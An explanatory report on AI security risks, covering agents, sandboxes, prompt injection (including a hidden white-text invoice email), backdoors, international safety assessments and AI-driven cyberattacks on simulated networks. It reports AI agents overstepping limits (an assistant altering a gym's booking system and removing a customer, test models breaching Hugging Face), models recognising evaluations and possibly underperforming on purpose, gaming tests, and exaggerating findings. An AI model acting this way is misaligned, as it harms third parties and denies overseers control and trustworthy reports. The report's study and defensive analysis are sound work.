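# Security Risks from General-Purpose AI and Preparedness for Incidents and Shutdown

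## General-purpose AI models and the ways they can threaten security

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, coding and operating other software. Most earlier AI programs did only one thing, such as playing chess or ranking search results. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general-purpose models, and the most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. People use these models because they can do so many things, but this range of abilities also raises security concerns. For example, a model that can write working software can also write malicious software, and one that can operate a computer can use it to cause damage.

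### Training, weights and inference

A model acquires its abilities through training rather than having them programmed by hand. Its developer, the organisation that trains it and usually runs it for others, sets up a neural network, which is a very large number of simple calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. To train the network, the developer feeds it examples, measures how wrong its output is, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

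The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, divides the development of general-purpose AI models into stages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers make the model usable by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they do not. Models refuse dangerous requests largely because of post-training, so this behaviour is also a pattern in the weights. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

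Training a model leaves the developer with a set of files containing its weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, describes the weights as the whole investment in a compact form that a computer can run. A competitor with a copy could use it, retrain it or sell access to it at almost no extra cost, without needing the original training data or repeating the original training run.

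Inference means running a trained model to produce an output. Chips in a data centre load the model's weights and use them to calculate a reply to each request, without changing the weights. To serve millions of requests, a developer runs many copies of the same weights at once, often on rented chips and in shared data centres far apart. Users normally reach those copies through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Users receive only the model's replies, while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. The developer can also use filters to block dangerous requests before they reach the model and dangerous answers before they reach the user.

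### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides whether to act on it. An agent is a model set up to take actions itself, over many steps, using software tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. It works in a loop in which the model produces a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model as input for its next request. The loop continues until the task ends or someone stops it.

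An AI agent's mistake has often taken effect before anyone checks it, whereas a chatbot's mistake does no harm until somebody relies on it. Agents also read text from sources their owners do not control, such as web pages, attachments and messages from strangers. Cybersecurity agencies from five countries argue in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that an agent's access rights directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, though they note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

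One way to limit an agent's reach is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems. Sandboxes differ in which connections they block, so the term means little unless those are specified. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran agents inside virtual machines that cut them off from the institute's other systems, but deliberately left internet access on because a capable human attacker would have it too. Anthropic, by contrast, meant to keep Claude off the internet during 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, but an error left the connection open in a handful of them, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*.

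### Where control sits

Whether anyone can step in when a model causes trouble depends largely on who holds its weights and whose machines run them. The developer of a model such as Claude controls both, so it can examine suspicious requests, block an account, tighten a filter, replace the model with a corrected version or withdraw it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts it had caught using Claude in work that could have helped with biological weapons. Anthropic could see the misuse partly because the requests ran through its own systems. The developer's control is limited, however, because a company that builds an agent on the developer's model decides what the agent may read, which tools it has and whose approval it needs.

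Developers also use models that the public cannot access, sometimes for months before a release. The developer holds every control over these models, and outsiders know very little about what they do. Keeping a model in-house limits who can give it instructions, but does not by itself limit which systems it can affect. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that, according to OpenAI, a pre-release model under internal testing took part in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Meta made a similar admission two weeks later. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that a Meta model exploited a flaw in another company's service after an outside testing firm mistakenly gave it internet access.

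An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, is one whose weights anyone can download. Whoever runs a copy has the same power over it as Anthropic has over Claude. A hospital can run one on its own machines and keep its patients' data in the building, but a criminal can remove the refusals through further training and run the copy without filters. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". Bengio and colleagues are more measured, saying that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards and that the worry is the determined minority. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall copies of the old one.

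A stolen copy of a closed model, like an open-weight model, could be used outside the developer's control. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes how a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. Blocking accounts would not help, because the thief would not need one. The theft might go unnoticed, since the developer would still have its own copy and its service would run as before. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

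### What a security risk consists of

Security specialists define "risk" fairly exactly. Most definitions in the *risk* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary make it depend on how much harm an event would do and how likely the event is. The event can happen only if a source of harm reaches something of value through a weakness.

A "threat" is a source of harm. NIST's *negative risk* entry includes a definition that covers any circumstance or event that could damage an organisation, a person or a country through an information system, so a threat can be an accident, such as a botched software update, as well as a deliberate act, such as a burglary. A "vulnerability" is a flaw that lets the harm happen. An "asset" is anything of value. ASPR's *Appendix B*, a glossary from the US health department's emergency-preparedness office, uses NIST's broad definition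 of an asset, which includes people and other organisations as well as computers.

A security risk requires a threat, a weakness and an asset, and if any one of them is missing, there is no risk. An agent with no access to a bank account cannot lose money from it, however badly the agent behaves. Defenders who cannot remove a threat can therefore still repair the weakness or move the asset out of reach.

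An AI model can be the tool, the source, or the target of a security threat. It is a tool when someone uses it to cause harm deliberately, which is misuse. It is the source when it causes harm that nobody intended, which is a malfunction. It is a target when it has a weakness that an attacker can exploit or when its weights are worth stealing.

### Misuse, malfunction and attacks on models

A model may be working as designed when someone misuses it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an insider who asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it installs the patch and erases evidence of network traffic.

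On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported a malfunction in an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the case to what researchers call specification gaming, in which a system reaches its stated goal by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. Only a place in a gym class was at stake here, but the same kind of shortcut could be much more serious on a company's servers, where an agent told to maximise running time might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.

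Attacks on models take several forms. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The model may follow them as if its owner had written them, because it receives the owner's instructions and the material it has to work on as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, and corrupts the data from which the model learns.

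Bengio and colleagues give particular attention to tampering, which is secret interference with a model's development. Tampering could leave a backdoor that makes the model behave in a certain way under certain conditions. In experiments, researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that an attacker could do this in practice. Experts disagree about whether security measures would be enough to prevent it.

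Someone who steals a model's weights obtains the model itself, without changing its behaviour. People sometimes confuse this with distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. A distilled model imitates some of the stronger model's abilities. Because distillation requires only access to the stronger model's outputs, tighter security for the weights would not prevent it, but monitoring for suspicious patterns of use might.

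### One payment, three explanations

Suppose a building firm uses an AI agent to handle invoices. The agent reads the accounts inbox, checks each invoice against the firm's orders and pays through the firm's bank. One Friday it sends £40,000 to a criminal's account. The bank statement would look the same in each of the following cases.

Perhaps a clerk who is sharing the money with the criminal asked the agent to pay, which is misuse. The agent interpreted the request correctly, and the weakness is that one clerk could order a payment of that size without a second signature. The firm suspends the clerk's access, calls the police and starts requiring the second signature. Retraining the model would achieve little, because the request looked like any other.

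Perhaps the clerk was honest and asked the agent to clear all overdue bills before the weekend. The agent paid them all, including a fake invoice that the clerk had marked as disputed. This is a malfunction because the agent misread its task. The fraudster who sent the invoice was trying to fool the firm and did nothing to the agent. Suspending the clerk would be unfair, and it wouldn't help, since a colleague's request could end the same way. The firm should stop the agent from making payments for anyone until it has rewritten the task and tested the agent on disputed invoices. It should also tell the developer, whose other customers may have the same problem.

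Prompt injection could also cause the payment without anyone at the firm asking for it. For example, an email from a supposed supplier might contain white text on a white background, with an instruction to send £40,000 to a new account. Clearer orders from the clerk might not have prevented this. The firm has to stop the agent reading outside mail, search for other messages with the same text, and check everything the agent did after opening the email, because the hidden text may have contained further instructions, such as to forward contracts. The lasting fix is to ensure that an agent that reads outside mail cannot make payments without approval. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to look for the same attack on other customers. A firm running an open-weight model on its own machines has to handle the incident itself.

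On the Friday, the firm will not know which explanation is true. It can still ask the bank to stop the payment and cut the agent's access to the account, since both steps make sense whatever the cause. To find the cause, the firm needs a record of what the agent read as well as what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar scenario, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's own rights to approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its normal work, which delays discovery. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to decide before deployment who monitors an agent and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The building firm would need someone who can be reached on a Friday afternoon and has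 the authority to disconnect the agent from the bank.

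## What international assessments conclude and how they weigh evidence

Few governments can test a frontier model themselves, so most rely on scientists to read the research and tell them how serious the risks are. Two international groups now do this for many countries.

### Who writes the two assessments

World leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The first edition came out in January 2025, followed by two short updates late that year and a second edition in February 2026. The report's writers felt that AI was moving too fast for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the report's chair.

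Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, leads a writing team of more than 30 people and is ultimately responsible for the text. Outside specialists review early drafts, and senior researchers, civil society groups, companies and the report's international advisory panel review a later one. The writers decide what to do with the comments. The companies that reviewed the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, Meta and OpenAI. Developers' comments are useful because they know things about their models that nobody else does, but they also have an interest in how the report describes them.

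Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They make no specific policy recommendations.

The other assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed its 40 members and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to the United Nations. They first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings, according to the panel's later press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control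 Came Together in 2026* (2026). The preliminary report reflects a broad consensus, but no member has to endorse the whole report. The panel intends to consult outside experts more widely now that the report is out, whereas Bengio's other team consulted them before publishing.

The UN Panel covers far more topics than the Safety Report, including schools, farming, jobs and children's rights, but its mandate excludes military AI, a large omission for anyone interested in security. The mandate also requires the panel's work to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Members don't always follow this rule. For example, they call for liability and incident-reporting rules that take account of who controls an agent, and they describe a UN-based forum for developers and governments as a promising option.

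Like Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir link the two groups. Both advised on the Safety Report and sit on the UN Panel, which also cites the Safety Report for several of its main conclusions. When the two assessments agree, it is partly because the same people have read the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if two separate groups had reached it.

### How their security findings compare

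The UN Panel's chapter on security describes AI as both a means of attack and a target. The Panel is most concerned about agents, which are vulnerable to data poisoning and prompt injection. In tests of prompt injection, attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts, which is the worst result on record rather than an average. The chapter also covers fake media, energy use and the position of poorer countries, which depend on foreign software and are less able to cope when it fails.

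Both groups find that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks and that the same abilities help defenders. Bengio and colleagues left open which side would gain more. They also noted that several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. The UN Panel thinks AI is lowering the expertise that such work requires, but says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the size of the risk.

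The two groups differ more on loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The UN Panel made no such judgment in July, and found that existing oversight could not adequately manage the risk and that cases of agents violating their instructions were accumulating.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

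Many of the numbers in both assessments come from capability tests, in which researchers give a model a task and score the result. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A good score is strong evidence that a model can do the task under the conditions of the test, unless the answers were in its training data. Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private to prevent this.

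Tests also become less useful as models improve. The best models now answer about 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, so it can no longer distinguish between very capable models. Even a new test may poorly predict how a model performs in practical use, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. A low score shows only that a model failed in one particular set-up. The UN Panel wants evaluators to test the whole system that people will use, including its tools and surroundings, because a model that fails alone may succeed with internet access and a patient user.

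Uplift studies compare people who have a model's help with similar people who have only their usual resources, such as a search engine. The difference in results is the uplift. If researchers assign people to the two groups at random, they can be fairly confident that the model caused the difference. But they can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use written plans or harmless laboratory work and then judge how much success on those tasks would matter in a real attempt.

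What a study measures can change its conclusion. The UN Panel describes a 2025 trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but those who had relied on the chatbot underperformed in a later assessment. Researchers who looked only at the practice problems would have reported a large benefit and missed the weaker learning. Similarly, a study that scores plans for a weapon may not show how hard it is to turn a good plan into a working device.

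Developers and security companies also publish threat-intelligence reports about attackers they have detected. These reports show that people misuse models in practice, which no laboratory study can show. However, a company can describe only the misuse it noticed, and it decides what to publish. A developer cannot see what someone does with an open-weight model on a private machine. It is also hard to know whether an attacker would have succeeded without AI.

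Incident records have a similar weakness. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both keep databases of AI incidents. One well-documented case shows that a failure can happen outside a laboratory. The number of cases is less informative, since it can rise just because more people use AI or more journalists write about it. To work out how often AI causes harm, researchers would also need to know how often people used it without incident.

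Both groups use forecasts to assess events that have not happened yet. Bengio and colleagues included four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress. The UN Panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, doubled every four to seven months. An agent that starts with half-hour tasks would reach tasks of a little over five hours after two years at the seven-month rate, and 32 hours at the four-month rate. A forecast can show what follows from a trend or what informed people expect, but it does not prove that the trend will continue.

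### Models that recognise tests

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in real use roughly as it did in the test. Bengio and colleagues found that models had more commonly begun to distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Details such as an invented company or an unusually easy opportunity to misbehave can reveal that a scenario is a test.

A model's ability to recognise a test becomes a problem if the model then behaves differently. The UN Panel warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, with or without a person's instructions. Evaluators might then approve a model that is more dangerous than it looks. Models also find loopholes in tests, which can raise their scores without reflecting real ability. Low scores on dangerous tasks now give little reassurance, although high scores are still a warning once evaluators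 have ruled out cheating.

OpenAI has since found more signs that its GPT-6.2 Astra model recognised evaluations, according to the company's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026).

Evaluators can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, though this helps only if the written reasoning matches what produces the answer. They can also train a second program to detect dishonesty from the model's internal calculations. Outsiders can train such a program for a closed model only if the developer gives them unusually deep access. Evaluators can also keep monitoring the model after release, when the users and tasks are real, but by then it may already have done the damage that the test was supposed to prevent.

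### What changed after February 2026

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and some of their statements soon became outdated. They wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026) put the figure at multiple hours, probably because it included tasks that agents could complete only some of the time. According to Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*, a Romanian summary of the report, agents would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if the trend held. By December 2026, the strongest agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

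AI also now looks more capable of hacking than it did in February, when Bengio and colleagues cited an agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a competition. By July, the UN Panel reported that new models had found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks.

The statement in February's International AI Safety Report that is hardest to defend after the Hugging Face intrusion is that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The UN Panel published a brief on the intrusion on 21 September, and in the Panel's press release Bengio, who led the February report, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The intrusion still falls short of loss of control as the report defined it, because the definition requires that there be no clear path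 to regaining control, and people did stop the agents. The UN Panel's looser definition requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that agents will stay controllable.

The panel's tone was less consistent. Its press release warned that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", while several members warned the same day against apocalyptic language, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026). Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and that distinction helps in reading the brief. The brief lists failures that happened in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack,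 UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Whether more capable agents will learn to plan around better safeguards is an extrapolation, and experts disagree about it.

The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

### The evidence dilemma

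Both groups think policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". As Bengio and colleagues describe it, governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The UN Panel puts more weight on the danger of waiting. The argument depends on four claims, some better supported than others.

The claim that capabilities change fast is the best supported. Test scores exaggerate practical progress, but the claim also rests on the events of 2026, which went beyond the February projections. Progress could still slow, which Bengio and colleagues considered plausible, and that would give research on the risks time to catch up.

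Evidence usually arrives late because a careful study takes months, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it appears. But the delay varies. Solid evidence already exists on AI-generated media and cybersecurity weaknesses, and the UN Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face intrusion about two months after the event. Some of the delay is also avoidable. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, so a law that gave independent evaluators more access would produce some evidence sooner. The UN Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

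There is less evidence for the claim that early action entrenches bad measures. The UN Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured, so it is difficult to show whether early rules have failed or worked. Entrenchment is still plausible. If a 2023 law had required every model to take a particular safety test, it might now rely on a test that models recognise. The panel also objects to banning children from all generative AI, since a ban would deny them useful educational and health tools and would not protect adults. Legislators can give a rule an expiry date or let a regulator update it, although companies find it harder to plan around rules that keep changing.

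Whether to wait for more evidence depends on whether the harm can be undone and on how much acting now would cost. A developer can correct a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall open weights. Suppose a measure costs £1 million and would prevent £100 million of harm if a risk proved real. On average, it pays for itself if the risk has more than a 1% chance of being real. If the measure cost £50 million, the chance would have to be above 50%, and it might be better to wait for evidence if it is likely to arrive before the harm does. This calculation is hard to apply to the most severe risks because nobody can put reliable numbers on them.

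Some measures are worth taking whatever the evidence eventually shows. The UN Panel's immediate lesson from the July intrusion was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and a company benefits from fixing those even if no AI agent ever attacks it. Incident reporting and independent testing also produce some of the evidence that policymakers are waiting for. These measures have drawbacks. For example, monitoring how people use a model can intrude on their privacy, and developers have no common standard for avoiding this. The dilemma is most serious for decisions that these measures don't settle, such as whether a developer should withhold a model's weights or stop training a more capable one, because a mistake in either direction could have serious consequences.

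## Cyberattacks carried out with AI

Cyberattacks are among the best-documented misuses of general-purpose AI models, because researchers can safely rehearse them on simulated networks and real attacks often leave traces on the victims' computers. In both kinds of attack, a person chooses the goal, unlike in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which nobody intended.

### Where AI helps in an attack

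In most intrusions, the attackers find a target, look for a weakness, get in, spread from the first computer to others, and then steal data or do damage. AI can reduce the skill, time or money they need, more at some stages than at others.

To find a target, attackers learn which of an organisation's systems can be reached from the internet, who works there and which outside firms can log in. This work is tedious but not difficult, so AI mainly saves time. An AI agent can examine thousands of organisations, including ones too small to have been worth a person's time.

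The weakness may be a guessable password, a badly configured system or a software flaw. If the maker has already published a fix for the flaw, the attackers need only find an organisation that has not installed it. A flaw the maker does not know about is called a zero-day. Finding one used to take rare expertise, so this is probably where AI most reduces the skill attackers need. In late October 2026, governments and companies rushed to update their systems after AI helped to uncover two critical flaws in a programming language used by 70% of websites, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

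Attackers then get in by exploiting the weakness or by deceiving someone. At large organisations in the UK, 88% of incidents began with attackers exploiting a public-facing program, sending a deceptive message, misusing a genuine account or breaking into a remote-access service, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. All four methods are older than modern AI, but a model makes them easier to carry out, for example by writing a persuasive message in the victim's own language.

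The first computer that attackers break into rarely holds what they want, so they have to spread through the network, working out how it fits together and adapting when something fails. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 used AI to write malicious software, but only about 54 used it to spread through a network. Once attackers reach the data, a model can read thousands of documents and pick out the valuable ones, which saves them labour more than it replaces skill.

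Modest help at each stage can make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each of the five stages, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 80%, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time.

### Assistance, partial automation and autonomous operation

People use the phrase "AI-powered attack" for three different levels of AI involvement. In an assisted attack, a person carries out the attack and asks a model for help with parts of it, such as writing a program. In a partially automated attack, an AI agent carries out many of the steps while people make the important decisions, such as which system to enter next. In an autonomous attack, a person supplies the goal and some way of reaching the target, and the agent does the rest.

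Skilled labour has always limited the number of attacks. An attacker who only gets assistance from AI still has to spend hours on each victim, but one with autonomous agents can attack as many victims at once as the budget allows. According to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*, Ben Dewar-Powell, head of information security at AISI, expected campaigns to take hours instead of weeks and to run in parallel. Agents can therefore increase crime without being better than skilled hackers, as long as they are cheap enough to use against many victims.

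In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted that until 2027 attackers would use AI to improve their existing methods rather than invent new ones, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. That prediction has mostly held up, but the share of an attack that a model can carry out alone has changed faster than the methods.

### How long a task models can complete

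AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures AI's progress in hacking by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. The UN Panel cited the same kind of measure for software tasks. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From a model's success rates, the researchers calculate the length of task that it would complete 80% of the time. They limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that they can compare older and newer models.

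Claude Sonnet 4.5's result was 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed at four out of five tasks of this kind that take an expert 16 minutes, regardless of how long the model takes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. A task length of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster rate. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software tasks set by METR, a research non-profit, so the trend does not depend on a single set of tasks.

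Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that the test could barely measure them. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend. It also could not find the point at which they would begin to fail, because the set had no harder tasks.

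### Attacks on simulated networks

Short tasks mostly test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many skills in the right order, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

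Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range modelled on an industrial control network, in 3 of 10. The original version had never finished Cooling Tower. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested, and the developer may already have a better one under the same name.

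Both networks were easier to attack than most real ones. AISI had built weaknesses into them and gave the model access at the start. Nobody was watching for intruders, there were no defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. On a real network, a careless attacker might lose access after five steps and never reach step 32. The results showed that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network if someone gave it access, but they did not show what it could do against an organisation with good defences.

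AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges, and AISI did not plant a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved it without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

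The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The researchers gave the models only an objective, and the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

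Zero Energy still differs from a real company in several ways. It had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had to switch off some standard protections for technical reasons, and the systems lacked recent updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies now use. A set-up error let the models reach internal systems without breaking in first, which AISI had not intended, although the models still had no passwords. AISI had also disabled the model safeguards that would normally hinder a public user.

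The test may also understate what the agent can do, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a skilled person guiding it could all have improved the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks by themselves. That is reasonable, because Zero Energy may be more secure than many of those networks.

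### AI's part in real attacks

The clearest case of partial automation is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers disguised the work as legitimate security testing and got into a few of the targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The attackers could not fully trust Claude, because it sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details.

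AI's role in this campaign is unusually well established because the requests ran through Anthropic's systems. But outsiders had to rely on the company's account for most of it, since Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces that other defenders could check. The estimate of 80 to 90% describes how much of the work AI did, and a well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations without AI by using more people and more time.

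By autumn 2026, many more attackers were using agents. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software frameworks that security testers originally built to check their clients' defences. These frameworks coordinate several agents, and criminals run them on cheap open-weight models or on closed models, using access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC named Artex as the most prominent framework. Attackers reportedly used it in October to compromise the European Commission.

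The NCSC found that the frameworks exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave the typical attacker no new abilities. They can still be an uplift, as the NCSC described them, because the agents work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers and cost little to run. The security company Infrawatch found frameworks of this kind on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of those machines may belong to companies testing their own systems rather than to attackers.

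Japan has better figures on the number of breaches but worse evidence on what caused them. Its privacy regulator received 2,094 reports of unauthorised access between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous financial year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Of these, 830 came in the first 16 days of October, about 52 a day, up from 10 a day in September.

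The reports are only a rough guide to how many attacks occurred and when. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so an October report may concern an earlier attack. *Double Trouble*, an article on the Japanese news site Nippon.com, points out that a single attack on a cloud provider can lead to reports from many of its customers. The total of 260 million people affected, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once. But the data exclude banks and telecoms companies, so they miss some breaches. *Double Trouble* reports that AI is believed to have helped with many of the attacks but gives no share. The timing matches the rise that the NCSC saw, so AI plausibly caused part of the increase, but the timing doesn't show how large a part.

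On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. It did not name the victims or the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These statements are good evidence that such attacks happen, but not of how common they are compared with ordinary ones. People can also be too quick to suspect an attack. US officials attributed most of that autumn's widespread technology outages to technical faults.

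The FBI also published 102 internet addresses and technical signs associated with Artex (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Defenders can use these to recognise the tool in their records. Identifying who used it is harder because both criminals and state-backed groups use it. US officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China used Artex to breach an unclassified CIA system and an FBI crime database, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China denies it.

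### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Attackers and defenders can run the same search for weaknesses, either to break in or to make repairs. Which side benefits more depends on who searches first and how quickly each can act on what it finds. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, has said that models like Mythos Preview could be a net positive for defence if they have proper safeguards, but David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expects attackers to benefit more, at least in the short term.

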